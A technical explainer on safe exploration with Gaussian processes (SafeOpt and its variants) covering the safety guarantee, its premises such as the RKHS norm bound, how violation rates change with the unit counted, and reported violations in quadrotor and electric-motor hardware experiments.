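# Safety violations in hardware tests of safe exploration with Gaussian processes

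## What a Gaussian-process safety guarantee promises

Safe exploration with Gaussian processes is a method for tuning a machine by experiment while keeping every experiment within set limits. An engineer tries out settings one at a time on a controller, an engine or a particle accelerator, without an exact model of how they affect its behaviour. Each test of a setting is a trial, and the whole sequence of trials by one algorithm from one starting point is a run. After every trial, a statistical model called a Gaussian process (GP) predicts a safety value for each untried setting, along with an uncertainty. The algorithm may pick only settings whose worst plausible safety value is within the limit.

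The best-known algorithm of this kind is SafeOpt. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues introduced it in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), with a proof that, under stated assumptions, every trial is safe with a probability the user chooses beforehand. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause then used a modified version to tune a flying robot in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015). In *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026) credit Berkenkamp's group with bringing the idea into control engineering and robotics.

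Machines using such algorithms have nevertheless crossed their limits. In one early case, reported in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, a quadrotor crashed while Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016) were tuning it with a limit on tracking performance alone. The crash is consistent with the theorem, which applies only to a mathematical function with particular properties. The proof assumes those properties, and engineers have to judge whether a given machine has them.

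### Predicting safety from a few trials

A drone's controller might have a single gain, a number that sets how hard it corrects an error in position. If the gain is too high, the drone oscillates. In this example, the safety function g(a) is the permitted angular speed minus the peak angular speed reached during a short flight with gain a. A positive margin is safe, and the limit is zero. Nobody knows g in advance, and each flight gives one noisy measurement of it.

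A GP treats the values of g at any collection of gains as jointly Gaussian random variables. The engineer supplies a kernel k(a, a′), which fixes how strongly the values at two gains go together. Berkenkamp and his co-authors used the Matérn kernel on their quadrotor:

k(a, a′) = κ²(1 + √3·r)·exp(−√3·r), with r = |a − a′|/l

Here κ is the typical size of the function values and l is the lengthscale, the distance over which values stay similar. The kernel hyperparameters are κ, l and the assumed noise level. A short lengthscale lets the margin change quickly from one gain to the next, so a flight at one gain provides little information about the margin at nearby gains.

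Suppose the drone has flown n times, with readings collected in a vector y and noise of standard deviation s. The GP then gives a posterior mean μ(a), its best prediction at gain a, and a posterior standard deviation σ(a), its uncertainty there:

μ(a) = k(a)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

σ²(a) = k(a, a) − k(a)ᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹k(a)

The vector k(a) holds the kernel values between a and the gains already flown, K holds the kernel values among those gains, and I is the identity matrix. The mean μ(a) is a weighted sum of past readings. The standard deviation σ(a) is small near the gains already flown and grows with distance from them. The confidence bounds are μ(a) ± βσ(a), where the confidence scaling β is the number of standard deviations added and subtracted.

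Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let κ = 1, l = 0.4 and s = 0.1, and let the candidate gains be 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The engineer knows that 1.0 is safe, and the first flight there gives a margin of 1.5. A second flight at 1.1 gives 1.4. With β = 2 for the sake of illustration, the GP formulas yield these values:

| Gain | Mean, after one trial | Std. deviation | Lower bound | Mean, after two trials | Std. deviation | Lower bound |
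|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 1.29 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 1.29 |
| 1.1 | 1.38 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 1.40 | 0.10 | 1.21 |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 0.62 | −0.08 | 1.19 | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| 1.3 | 0.93 | 0.78 | −0.63 | 0.96 | 0.58 | −0.19 |

After one flight, the GP predicts a comfortable margin at a gain of 1.2, but its lower bound there is below zero, so that gain is not yet allowed. The flight at 1.1 barely changes the prediction for 1.2 but nearly halves the uncertainty, which makes 1.2 available.

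### One round of SafeOpt

SafeOpt repeats this reasoning. It starts from at least one setting that the engineer vouches for and computes the bounds for every candidate. The settings that pass form the certified set, which is the algorithm's current estimate of the safe set, the settings that truly respect the limit. The safe set itself remains unknown, and the guarantee amounts to keeping the certified set inside it.

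SafeOpt chooses each trial from two groups of settings within the certified set. Potential maximizers are settings whose upper bound on performance is at least as high as the best lower bound, so they could still be the best choice. Potential expanders are settings where a favourable reading would certify a new setting. The algorithm picks the setting with the widest confidence interval from the two groups, runs the trial, adds the reading to the data, recomputes the GP and repeats. In the drone example, the first certified set is {1.0, 1.1}, and the algorithm flies 1.1 because its interval is almost four times as wide as the one at 1.0. The certified set then grows to include 1.2. The widest intervals tend to lie at the edge of the certified set, so the algorithm runs its early trials near the limit of what its data cover.

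The original algorithm certifies settings using a Lipschitz constant L, an upper bound on the slope of the safety function. A setting x′ enters the certified set if, for some already certified setting x, the lower bound at x minus L times the distance to x′, the most the function could fall between them, is at least the limit. With L = 10 per unit of gain, the lower bound of 1.29 at gain 1.0 certifies every gain within 0.129 of 1.0, so 1.1 passes and 1.2 fails. Sui and colleagues also noted that the GP bounds alone could certify settings.

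Roboticists took up that second option. Berkenkamp and colleagues saw the Lipschitz constant L as one more number to tune, and their 2015 version certifies a setting whenever its own lower bound clears the limit, as in the table. The 2016 follow-up paper extended the method to several safety functions, all of which a setting must satisfy, and proved that the safety guarantee holds without L. However, dropping L loses the proof that the algorithm will eventually explore everything it could safely reach. It also makes safety depend entirely on the GP. In the original version, an engineer who knows the slope of the safety function can supply that physical knowledge through L, but the robotics version has no such safeguard against a bad kernel or a bad β.

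### The theorem

The user picks a small failure probability δ, such as 0.01. Sui and colleagues proved that if their premises hold and β follows their formula, every trial in the run is safe with probability at least 1 − δ, however long the run lasts. With the same probability, after a finite number of trials the algorithm also comes within a chosen accuracy of the best setting it can safely reach. In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues proved the corresponding result for several limits, with a single δ covering all of them together.

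The proof is short once the confidence bounds are established. If the true function lies between its bounds at every setting and after every trial, then any setting whose lower bound clears the limit is safe, and the algorithm tries only those settings. The hard part is choosing β large enough for the bounds to hold for all settings and trials at once. The rule that two standard deviations cover about 95 per cent of cases doesn't ensure this, because a standard deviation describes the uncertainty at one setting at one moment.

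The formula of 2015 was very cautious. It sets the squared scaling to 2B + 300γ·log³(t/δ), where B bounds the squared size of the function in a sense defined below, t counts trials and γ measures how much t trials could reveal about the function. At the tenth trial with δ = 0.01, and with γ set at a mere 1, the bounds already stretch over more than 300 standard deviations. No machine would ever leave its starting point. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, drew on later theory for a scaling that a computer can evaluate from the data at hand:

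β = B + (R/√λ)·√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ))

In this version, B bounds the size of the function, R bounds the noise, and λ is the noise variance entered into the GP. For the drone after one flight, R = 0.1, λ = 0.01, δ = 0.01 and B = 2 give β ≈ 5.7. The lower bound at gain 1.1 then falls from 0.62 to −0.80, and the algorithm would have to advance in steps much smaller than 0.1. Tightening the failure probability δ to 0.001 raises β only to about 6.3. Raising B to 10 instead raises β to 13.7, and the lower bound is then just 0.12 above the limit even at the gain already tested in flight. The assumed size of the function therefore has far more influence than the failure probability on what the algorithm will try.

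Since δ covers the whole run, it is a much stronger guarantee than the same number per trial. A one per cent risk at each of 30 trials could make the risk for the run as high as 30 per cent. The difference matters when reading hardware papers, because Berkenkamp and colleagues say that holding β constant roughly limits the failure probability per iteration rather than over all iterations. Some newer guarantees are also stated per iteration. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) heads the safety theorem for its SafeOpt-style algorithm "Per-iteration safety".

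The probability in the theorem is over the noise. As Fiedler and colleagues stress, the safety function is fixed and only the data are random. If the entire run were repeated many times on the same machine, with fresh measurement noise each time, at most a fraction δ of the runs would contain an unsafe trial. So δ is not the share of machines on which the method fails, and it does not account for the chance that the engineer chose the wrong kernel. If R were zero, δ would drop out of the formula and the bounds would hold with certainty, provided B were right.

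In the theorem, "safe" describes the underlying function value, not the outcome of a particular flight. Stenger and colleagues predict the two separately, with variance σ² for the underlying value and σ² plus the noise variance for the next reading. A gain with a true margin of 0.05 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1 is safe under the theorem, yet about three in ten readings there will fall below zero. If the noise is sensor error, those readings are false alarms. But the noise term often represents gusts or differences in starting position, and then the drone really does exceed its angular speed limit on those flights, even though the theorem still holds.

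### What has to be true of the machine

The guarantee rests on assumptions about the safety function, the noise and the starting point. The most technical one is that the safety function belongs to the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS) of the chosen kernel. This space contains the functions that can be built by adding up copies of the kernel centred at different settings, with weights that shrink fast enough. For a machine, the assumption means that the safety value varies with the settings in the way the kernel describes. Choosing the right family of kernel may not be enough, since Fiedler and colleagues point out that a function from the space of one lengthscale can fall outside the space of another. On a finite grid of settings, however, Sui and colleagues observe that every function belongs to the RKHS of many common kernels, so only the assumption about the function's size in that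 space restricts it.

That size is the RKHS norm, a measure of how large and how rough a function is relative to the kernel. For a function built from kernel copies with weights α₁, α₂ and so on, the squared norm is the sum of αᵢαⱼk(aᵢ, aⱼ) over all pairs. In the drone example, any function with a margin of 1 at both gain 1.0 and gain 1.1 has a norm of at least 1.02, while a function that drops from 1 at the first gain to −1 at the second has a norm of at least 5.3. Sharp drops give a function a large norm, and a sharp drop just past a well-behaved region is what an engineer has most reason to fear. Entering too small a B amounts to assuming that no such drop exists.

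The theorem requires a known upper bound on this norm, which is its hardest premise to meet. Fiedler and colleagues reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that turns realistic engineering knowledge into a numerical upper bound. Even exact function values at a finite number of settings generally yield only lower bounds. Guessing high doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can say what counts as high, and an excessive guess stops exploration, as B = 10 nearly did for the drone. Guessing low can cause safety violations. In Fiedler and colleagues' simulation, with a test function constructed to have a norm of 10 and δ set to 0.01, SafeOpt with the correct norm committed no violation in 10,000 runs. When they changed only the norm they entered, to 2.5, 1,338 of the 10,000 runs contained a violation, about thirteen times what δ allows. The confidence bounds are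 too narrow in such a case, and the algorithm receives no signal of the error.

Researchers are still looking for ways to estimate the RKHS norm or avoid needing it. *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026) tries to estimate it from samples of the function. Fiedler and his co-authors proposed an algorithm that instead certifies settings using only a slope bound and a noise bound, arguing that practitioners can judge those quantities. The user must still supply correct bounds, though an engineer can at least reason about a slope.

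The noise premise is that errors average out to zero whatever happened before, and that they stay within a known bound or at least have tails no heavier than a Gaussian of known width. On a machine, noise is everything that makes two trials of the same setting differ, including sensor error, disturbances and small differences in the starting position. Berkenkamp and colleagues had very accurate position measurements from an overhead camera system, but still set a noise level of five per cent of the initial cost to allow for errors in the quadrotor's starting position. A sensor that consistently reads too favourably violates the premise, and so does an occasional extreme outlier. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) addresses the choice of noise model, but its analysis still assumes a known RKHS norm.

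The function must also stay the same for the whole run. Batteries drain and parts heat up or wear, so a gain that was safe on the first flight may not be safe on the fortieth, but the GP's predictions still use the early measurement as if it were current. An engineer who can measure the changing condition, such as battery level, can add it to the GP as an input, but must then know at least one safe setting for every condition that arises. *Towards safe control parameter tuning in distributed multi-agent systems* (2025) adds time to the kernel for a similar reason. The norm bound then becomes a stronger assumption, because a single bound has to hold for the changing functions at every iteration.

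The initial settings must also be safe. This is usually the easiest premise to satisfy, since a machine in service already has settings that work, if poorly. Settings taken only from a simulation are a weaker basis, because the safety of the first trial then depends on the simulator being accurate. The original version of SafeOpt further requires a valid Lipschitz constant.

All of these premises concern the function that the engineer wrote down. For the crashed quadrotor, Berkenkamp and colleagues had defined safety as a minimum level of tracking performance. Aggressive settings tracked the reference well in theory, but they also amplified measurement noise, and the vehicle crashed. No choice of β or kernel would have helped, because a setting could satisfy the performance limit and still crash the vehicle. The researchers added a second safety function, which limited angular velocity to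 0.5 radians per second, and the algorithm then stopped expanding the safe set before it reached the dangerous region.

### Reading a violation

A violation on hardware may be a failure that the guarantee allows with probability up to δ, or it may mean that a premise was false. A single violation is not enough to tell which, but several runs can help. If the premises hold, δ is 0.01 and the noise is independent between runs, the chance that at least one of ten runs contains an unsafe trial is at most about 10 per cent, and the chance that two or more do is at most about 0.4 per cent. Two runs with violations out of ten are therefore strong evidence that a premise is false, but they do not show which one, because an underestimated norm and a drifting machine can produce the same results.

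This reasoning assumes that β was computed from the theorem. Fiedler and colleagues knew of no earlier implementation of SafeOpt or its variants that did this. The implementations they knew of used a fixed value, such as 2 or 3, or some other heuristic. Such a run has no δ, so its violations can't be compared with a permitted failure rate.

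## How violations are counted and reported

A violation rate depends on what researchers count as crossing a limit, and on whether they divide by the number of limits checked, trials, runs or hours of operation. In an invented example, these choices change the rate from less than 0.1 per cent to 80 per cent on the same data.

### One data set, ten rates

Suppose an engineer tunes the drone from the earlier example in five runs of 100 trials, each trial a five-second flight. The algorithm models three limits. Two are hard limits, because breaking them can wreck the drone. The drone must keep its angular speed at or below 0.5 radians per second and stay at least half a metre from any wall. The third is a soft limit on tracking error, and breaking it means only that the flight was too inaccurate to be useful. The last two columns below are calculated from the true safety values, which an engineer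 could not know on a real drone, and the other columns from sensor readings.

| Run | Over speed limit | Too near wall | Over error limit | Over any limit | Truly over any limit | Truly over a hard limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

Each cell is a number of flights. Some flights broke several limits, so they are counted in more than one column. One flight in run 5 broke all three limits.

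The engineer checked each of the 500 flights against three limits. Of these 1,500 checks, 29 (1.9 per cent) failed. These 29 breaches occurred on 24 flights (4.8 per cent) and in four of the five runs (80 per cent). The rate per check is the easiest to lower without making the flights safer. Adding a fourth limit that no flight came near would cut it to under 1.5 per cent and leave the other two rates unchanged.

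Leaving out the soft limit reduces the count to six flights and two runs. Whether leaving it out is fair depends on what a breach does to the equipment. Fiedler and colleagues point out that a robot crash that causes no damage may just be an unsuccessful experiment, and that accepting a few such crashes can allow bolder exploration and a better final result. They regard SafeOpt as a tool for cases where even one violation has very serious consequences. Researchers use the word "unsafe" for both kinds of violation. Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, tested SafeOpt on film recommendations and called a recommendation unsafe if the user had given the film fewer than four stars out of five.

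Counting violations by true values instead of readings lowers the rate per flight but raises the rate per run. Four flights truly broke a hard limit, compared with six according to the readings, but they fell in three runs instead of two. In run 4, the drone was too fast on one flight, but the reading was just inside the limit. *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* (2026) plots both kinds of count for a SafeOpt variant. The perceived violations stayed below the allowed rate, and only a few of them were real. On hardware, researchers normally have only the perceived count.

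The engineer may also have entered a tightened speed limit, say 0.45 instead of the nominal 0.5, to leave a margin for error. Suppose another 15 flights, spread over runs 1, 3 and 5, gave readings between the two values. The number of flights that broke a hard limit then rises from six to 21 if the tightened limit is used. Damage depends on the nominal limit, but the theorem concerns the limit the algorithm used, so a paper that uses two limits needs to give both counts.

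A plain count also gives every breach the same weight. The six speed readings over the nominal limit exceeded it by 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.30 radians per second. The largest breach accounts for 71 per cent of the total excess, or 96 per cent if the engineer squares each excess before adding. If the five small breaches lasted a tenth of a second each and the large one 1.5 seconds, the drone spent two seconds over the limit in 2,500 seconds of flying.

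In *VABO*, Xu, Jones and colleagues (2021) built an algorithm around the size of breaches. The user writes a function that converts each breach into a cost and sets a budget for the total cost of a run. A budget of zero makes the aim similar to SafeOpt's, while an infinite budget means violations are ignored. They tested the algorithm on a detailed simulation of a vapour compression system, used for cooling, in which the compressor can run slightly too hot for a short time. They add that the tolerable size and duration of a breach depend on the problem.

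Because a violation can last for many time steps, the count also depends on where one violation is taken to end and the next to begin. *Alpha* (2026), a study of simulated robot manipulation under injected faults that does not involve GPs, gives three figures for the same breaches: 124 scans in which the safety monitor detected a violation, two separate incidents, and 602 simulation steps. The incident count stayed at two whether the window for merging neighbouring detections was 1 step or 60, because each breach continued for hundreds of steps without a break. The count would be much more sensitive to the window if a machine crossed a limit briefly and often.

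For the drone, the full set of rates looks like this. Limits are nominal unless the row mentions a tightened one.

| What counts as a violation | Count | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time with a reading over the speed limit | 2 s | 2,500 s | 0.08% |
| Flight truly over a hard limit | 4 | 500 flights | 0.8% |
| Flight with a reading over a hard limit | 6 | 500 flights | 1.2% |
| Single limit broken, from readings | 29 | 1,500 checks | 1.9% |
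| Flight truly over any limit | 12 | 500 flights | 2.4% |
| Flight with a reading over a hard limit, speed limit tightened | 21 | 500 flights | 4.2% |
| Flight with a reading over any limit | 24 | 500 flights | 4.8% |
| Run with a reading over a hard limit | 2 | 5 runs | 40% |
| Run with a flight truly over any limit | 3 | 5 runs | 60% |
| Run with a reading over any limit | 4 | 5 runs | 80% |

### The count that tests the theorem

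The failure probability δ covers a whole run. Stenger and colleagues likewise define safe Bayesian optimization, the family of methods that includes SafeOpt, as optimizing without violating any constraint in any iteration. The only one of these rates comparable with δ is therefore the share of runs in which at least one trial truly broke a modelled limit. For the drone, that share is three out of five. If δ were 0.01 and the premises held, the probability of three or more such runs out of five independent ones would be about one in 100,000.

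The rate per flight can be badly misleading. Sixty per cent of the drone's runs contained an unsafe flight, but it truly broke a hard limit on only 0.8 per cent of its flights, which appears to satisfy δ = 0.01. Fiedler and colleagues correctly counted by run in their simulations, and found violations in 2,862 of 10,000 SafeOpt runs with β fixed at 2.

In a simulation, the true function is available, so violations can be counted from true values. On a machine, they have to be counted from noisy readings, and the number of runs with at least one violation is very sensitive to noise. Suppose every setting in a run is inside the limit by two noise standard deviations. Each reading then has a 2.3 per cent chance of falling on the wrong side, and over 100 trials with independent noise, about nine runs in ten will contain at least one false alarm. An engineer can repeat a suspect trial and average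 the readings, but this means running a possibly unsafe setting several more times.

Some hardware studies count events per session instead. *SEVI* (2026), which concerns reinforcement learning and not GPs, reports the mean and standard deviation of unsafe events over three three-hour sessions in which a real robot learned to insert a USB plug. SEVI had 57.1 per cent fewer unsafe events than a rival method, SQRL. These figures are enough to compare methods given equal time, but not to test a SafeOpt-style guarantee, because the number of sessions without any unsafe event can't be determined from a mean.

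### Promises that tolerate a share of unsafe trials

Zhang and his co-authors work with a different promise, in which the user chooses a tolerated share of unsafe trials, α. For a planned run of T trials with settings a₁ to a_T and safety function g, where negative values are unsafe, they define

violation rate = (number of trials t with g(aₜ) < 0) / T

and require it to be at most α. Their method borrows from conformal prediction, a family of techniques that adjust a model's stated uncertainty according to how often the model has been wrong.

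The algorithm keeps a running score that rises after each unsafe trial and falls slightly after each safe one. A higher score means a larger confidence scaling β. Once the score reaches 1, β becomes infinite, and the certified set shrinks to the initial settings, which the engineer has assumed to be safe. Under that assumption, the score can only fall from there, so it is bounded, and this limits the number of unsafe trials. The argument doesn't depend on the kernel or the RKHS norm, so the guarantee holds for any safety function, provided the readings are exact and the initial settings are safe.

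When readings are noisy, the guarantee becomes probabilistic: the violation rate stays at or below α with probability at least 1 − δ. To make it unlikely that a truly unsafe trial goes uncounted, the algorithm counts a trial as unsafe whenever its reading falls below a threshold set above the true safety limit. In one simulation with Gaussian noise, Zhang and colleagues used 25 trials and δ = 0.1, which puts the threshold about 2.6 noise standard deviations above the limit.

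SafeOpt's guarantee is the special case α = 0, where α is the permitted fraction of unsafe trials. In the drone data, the true violation rates of the five runs were 0, 0, 6, 2 and 4 per cent, so all five satisfy α = 0.1 but three violate SafeOpt's guarantee. A limit of α = 0.1 may be sensible for a film recommender, but it would permit ten crashes in a run of 100 drone flights, because it limits the number of unsafe trials regardless of how severe they are.

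A violation rate also depends on when the run stops. In a simulation with a mismatched kernel, Zhang and colleagues saw SafeOpt's rate stay above 0.3 for many trials and then drop below that level as more trials were run. For example, if six of the first 20 trials are unsafe and the next 80 are safe, the rate falls from 30 to 6 per cent, although any damage from the early trials remains. A run-level count doesn't fall when safe trials are added. The 2023 evidence for the conformal method came from simulated functions and existing data sets, so it includes no hardware violation rate to compare with the drone experiments.

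### What a count of zero supports

Many papers report no violations. If n trials are independent and each has the same probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For 30 trials the bound is about 9.5 per cent, which means that a machine that broke a limit on nearly one trial in ten would still have a one in twenty chance of completing 30 trials without a violation. For larger n, the bound is approximately 3/n.

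The same formula works for runs, which are the relevant unit for δ. Supporting δ = 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence takes 299 runs without a violation, or 473 if one of them contains a violation. At 30 five-second flights per run, 299 runs take about 12.5 hours of flight time, excluding battery changes. A robotics group is unlikely to do this for a single controller, so hardware tests are far better at refuting a small δ than at confirming one.

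*Quantum Safe-Set Bayesian Optimization for Quality Improvement in Fuselage Assembly* (2025) reports a violation rate of 0.000 ± 0.000 across five "trials" (complete runs of the optimization) and concludes that its safe-set constraints consistently prevent unsafe evaluations. With no violations in five runs, the 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the probability that a run contains a violation is 45 per cent. The "± 0.000" is the spread among five identical results, not a margin of error.

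Even the 9.5 per cent figure for 30 trials is too generous for a single SafeOpt run, because the algorithm picks each setting using the results so far and the risk varies between trials. Most of the danger comes from expanding the certified set. The later refinement of good settings adds many trials that were unlikely to fail.

The trials in one run are not independent. Earlier readings determine the algorithm's next setting, which is either safe or unsafe, so chance enters only through the noise in those readings, which all later trials share. All trials also share one kernel and one β. If the lengthscale is too long, the algorithm will be overconfident throughout the run, and if it is short enough, the whole run may be safe. Thirty safe trials in one run are therefore closer to one piece of evidence about the theorem's assumptions than to thirty. The theorem allows for this dependence,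 since its confidence bounds hold for settings chosen from past data, but the simple formula for zero counts requires independent trials.

Separate runs are a better basis for the bound, provided each starts afresh and the noise is independent between them. The bound applies to that machine with that kernel and starting point, and is weak evidence about a different drone. Researchers also tend to stop when something breaks, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did after the serious crash in their 2016 paper. A run that ends at its first violation contributes at most one unsafe trial, even if continuing would have produced more.

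### The quadrotor experiments as a reported success

The first experiment published by Berkenkamp and colleagues illustrates a typical success claim. The algorithm tuned two gains of a small commercial quadrotor, choosing among 10,000 combinations. It ran 30 trials with β = 2, each testing a one-metre change of position observed for five seconds. The account describes a single sequence of trials and gives no number of repeated runs. The 2016 version reports the result in one sentence: "No unsafe parameters below the safety threshold were evaluated on the real system."

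"Unsafe" in that sentence refers to performance. The researchers wanted to avoid gains that did significantly worse than the starting controller, and they set the threshold at 95 per cent of that controller's cost. The printed formula appears to contain a sign error, since taken literally it would put the starting controller below the threshold, so the description in words is more reliable. The threshold was a soft limit used as a proxy for a hard one, because the researchers reasoned that an unstable controller would usually perform much worse and so be excluded.

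The claim also rests on measurements that were noisy relative to the threshold. The researchers set the noise standard deviation at 10 per cent of the starting controller's performance. If that figure was accurate, a setting whose true performance violated the threshold by 5 per cent of the starting value would still have looked safe about three times in ten.

One run without a violation shows, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the probability of failure per run is at most 95 per cent, so it cannot support a small δ. The experiment is still a useful engineering result because it showed that the method could tune a real quadrotor in 30 flights without a crash, whereas ordinary Bayesian optimization would have begun with gains that make the controller unstable.

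The later experiments in the 2016 paper are harder to assess. For a flight around a circle, the limits were 0.2 metres of average tracking error and 0.5 radians per second of angular velocity. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that the algorithm evaluated only safe parameters, but they do not give the number of trials. They mention the crash in the body of the paper, where they explain why a performance limit is not enough, while the abstract describes the experiments as fast, automatic and safe.

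Abstracts generally omit violation counts. The two quadrotor abstracts give none, nor do those of Fiedler, Zhang or Xu and colleagues. Fiedler and colleagues give their run-level counts in the text and a table, while Zhang and colleagues plot violation rates as curves. The fuselage paper reports its violation rate of zero in a table and the numbers for one representative run in an appendix. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* uses a red cross in a figure to mark violations by older algorithms in a simulation, and introduces its own test on a robot arm with the statement that the algorithm "safely tunes" the controller. The electric motor drive study in the next section did publish hardware counts. To recompute every reading-based rate in the drone table, a reader would need a log of each trial's run, setting, entered limits and timed sensor readings.

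## Violations counted on an electric motor drive

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports how often each of six safe exploration algorithms crossed its limits while tuning the controller of an electric motor. Three of the algorithms, including the researchers' own SafeCtrlBO, crossed limits 139 times between them in 1,500 trials on the motor. In the paper's simulations, the same three ran 165,000 trials without a violation.

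### The motor and its three limits

The machine was a permanent-magnet synchronous motor, a type common in robot joints. Three nested controllers run it. An outer controller compares the motor's speed with the requested speed and passes a correction to two inner controllers, which regulate the electric current. One inner controller handles the part of the current that produces torque (the q-axis), and the other handles the part that affects magnetic flux (the d-axis). All three follow the same rule:

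output = kₚ × (latest error) + kᵢ × (sum of all errors so far)

Each controller therefore has two gains, and an engineer has to set all six together because the controllers affect one another. A grid as fine as the quadrotor's, which had 10,000 combinations of two gains, would have a trillion combinations of six.

In each trial, the motor ran with one choice of gains while the researchers recorded how it followed a requested speed. A trial took more than four minutes, so a run of 100 trials took several hours. The algorithms had to keep up to three quantities within limits.

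The performance score rewards a fast, accurate response:

f = 20(2.5 − tₛ) − 1.5Oₛ − 4eₛₛ

Here tₛ is the settling time (how long the speed takes to come within 2 per cent of its final value and stay there), Oₛ is the overshoot, and eₛₛ is the steady-state error (the speed error that remains once the motor has settled). The score had to stay above a threshold whose value Wang and colleagues don't give.

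The limit on steady-state error was meant to keep the motor stable. Its safety function, g₁ = 100 − 40eₛₛ, had to stay at or above zero, so the error could be at most 2.5 radians per second. This limit was loose, about 37 times the error reported for the starting controller.

The control-signal limit was meant to prevent currents large enough to damage the motor. Its safety function is g₂ = 100 − 0.001Σu(t)², where u is the control signal and the sum apparently covers the first second. This caps the sum of squares, a measure of the signal's energy, at 100,000. The researchers tie only this one of the three limits to hardware damage, which makes it the clearest hard constraint. However, it limits total energy, not peaks. A signal of 10 lasting 1,000 samples and a signal of 100 lasting ten samples both reach the cap, although the short spike may be far more dangerous to the electronics.

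### Six algorithms with the same confidence scaling

SwarmSafeOpt adapts SafeOpt to problems with many settings to tune. SwarmStageOpt does the same for StageOpt, a 2018 descendant of SafeOpt that first enlarges the certified set and then searches it for the best settings.

SafeCtrlBO also works in two stages. In the first 15 trials of each motor run, it considered only settings at the edge of the certified set, where the lower bound for at least one limit was very close to that limit. Among these, it chose the setting with the most uncertain performance. In the remaining 85 trials, it chose the certified setting with the highest upper bound on performance.

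Its kernel is a sum of 63 parts, one for every combination of the six gains, from single gains to all six. A part that depends on one gain alone lets a trial inform the GP about every setting with a similar value of that gain, however much the other five differ. This reduces the number of trials needed, but it also narrows the confidence bounds at settings far from any tested one. The narrower bounds are justified only if the gains act on the motor in roughly this additive way. Wang and colleagues argue that they do, because the inner and outer controllers work at different speeds.

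The other three algorithms were safe variants of LineBO, which searches along one line at a time through the space of settings. SafeCoordinateLineBO varies a single gain, SafeDescentLineBO follows the local slope of the GP's prediction, and SafeRandomLineBO picks a random direction.

All six algorithms used a confidence scaling β of 2. The researchers state a failure probability δ of 0.05 for the whole run, but they did not calculate β from it. They acknowledge that a fixed β cannot ensure strict safety and may occasionally lead to violations, "as also observed in our experiments".

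### The counts

Each algorithm completed five runs of 100 trials. The rates below follow from the published counts.

| Algorithm | Limits monitored | Recorded breaches | Breaches per 100 trials | Share of checks failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwarmSafeOpt | 3 | 39 | 7.8 | 2.6% |
| SwarmStageOpt | 3 | 61 | 12.2 | 4.1% |
| SafeCtrlBO | 3 | 39 | 7.8 | 2.6% |
| SafeCoordinateLineBO | 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2% |
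| SafeDescentLineBO | 1 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.8% |
| SafeRandomLineBO | 1 | 5 | 1.0 | 1.0% |

Even the number of unsafe trials is uncertain. A trial with a large steady-state error can break two limits, because the error enters both g₁ and the performance score. Wang and colleagues don't explain whether such a trial counts once or twice. If they counted every broken limit separately, SafeCtrlBO's 39 breaches could have come from as few as 13 of its 500 trials.

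The paper does not break the violations down by run, which a comparison with δ requires. SafeCtrlBO's violations could all have come from one run, or every run could have contained some. If each run had a 5 per cent chance of containing a violation, the chance of at least one such run in five would be 23 per cent. One such run would therefore be unremarkable, but the chance of two or more would be only 2.3 per cent.

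SwarmSafeOpt and SwarmStageOpt also had breaches, so each of the three algorithms had at least one run with a recorded violation. If δ = 0.05 held for all three and their runs were independent, the chance of this would be about 1.2 per cent. Even if the breaches were distributed as favourably as possible, the counts are hard to reconcile with the stated δ, unless many of the breaches were false alarms caused by measurement noise.

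The size of the breaches is also unknown. A trial that exceeded the energy limit by 0.1 per cent would count the same as one that exceeded it by 50 per cent.

For the same reason, it would be unwise to rank the algorithms by these numbers. One unlucky run with 22 extra breaches would account for the difference between SwarmStageOpt's 61 and the 39 recorded for each of the other two. SafeCtrlBO, the new algorithm, had the same total as the older SwarmSafeOpt, so there is no sign that it was safer on the motor.

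### Why the LineBO totals are lower

The LineBO variants can use only the performance score as a safety function, so they did not monitor steady-state error or the control signal, and the researchers recorded only their breaches of the performance threshold. A LineBO trial could have driven too much current through the motor without adding to the count. The totals of 1, 4 and 5 therefore cannot be compared with 39 or 61. Dividing by the number of checks doesn't make them comparable, because the three limits are not equally easy to break.

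The algorithms can be partially compared, but only on the performance threshold. Wang and colleagues say that most violations involved this threshold. If this applies to SafeCtrlBO's own 39 violations, at least 20 of them were of the performance threshold, or 4 per 100 trials. The worst LineBO variant had 1 per 100. Assuming that the threshold was the same for every algorithm, SafeCtrlBO violated it at least four times as often as that variant.

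That may be because SafeCtrlBO explores more aggressively. It can change all six gains between trials and by design tests the edge of the certified set, whereas LineBO searches along one line at a time.

### Were the breaches harmless?

Wang and colleagues posted a first draft in August 2024 with the same six counts and left further discussion of them to an appendix. In the journal version, they defend the result in the main text. They describe the performance threshold as soft, since falling below it means a large overshoot or a slow response rather than an unsafe motor, and they mention no damage to the motor. They also say that SafeCtrlBO's violations occurred mainly while it was expanding the certified set, and that other studies have reported similar violations.

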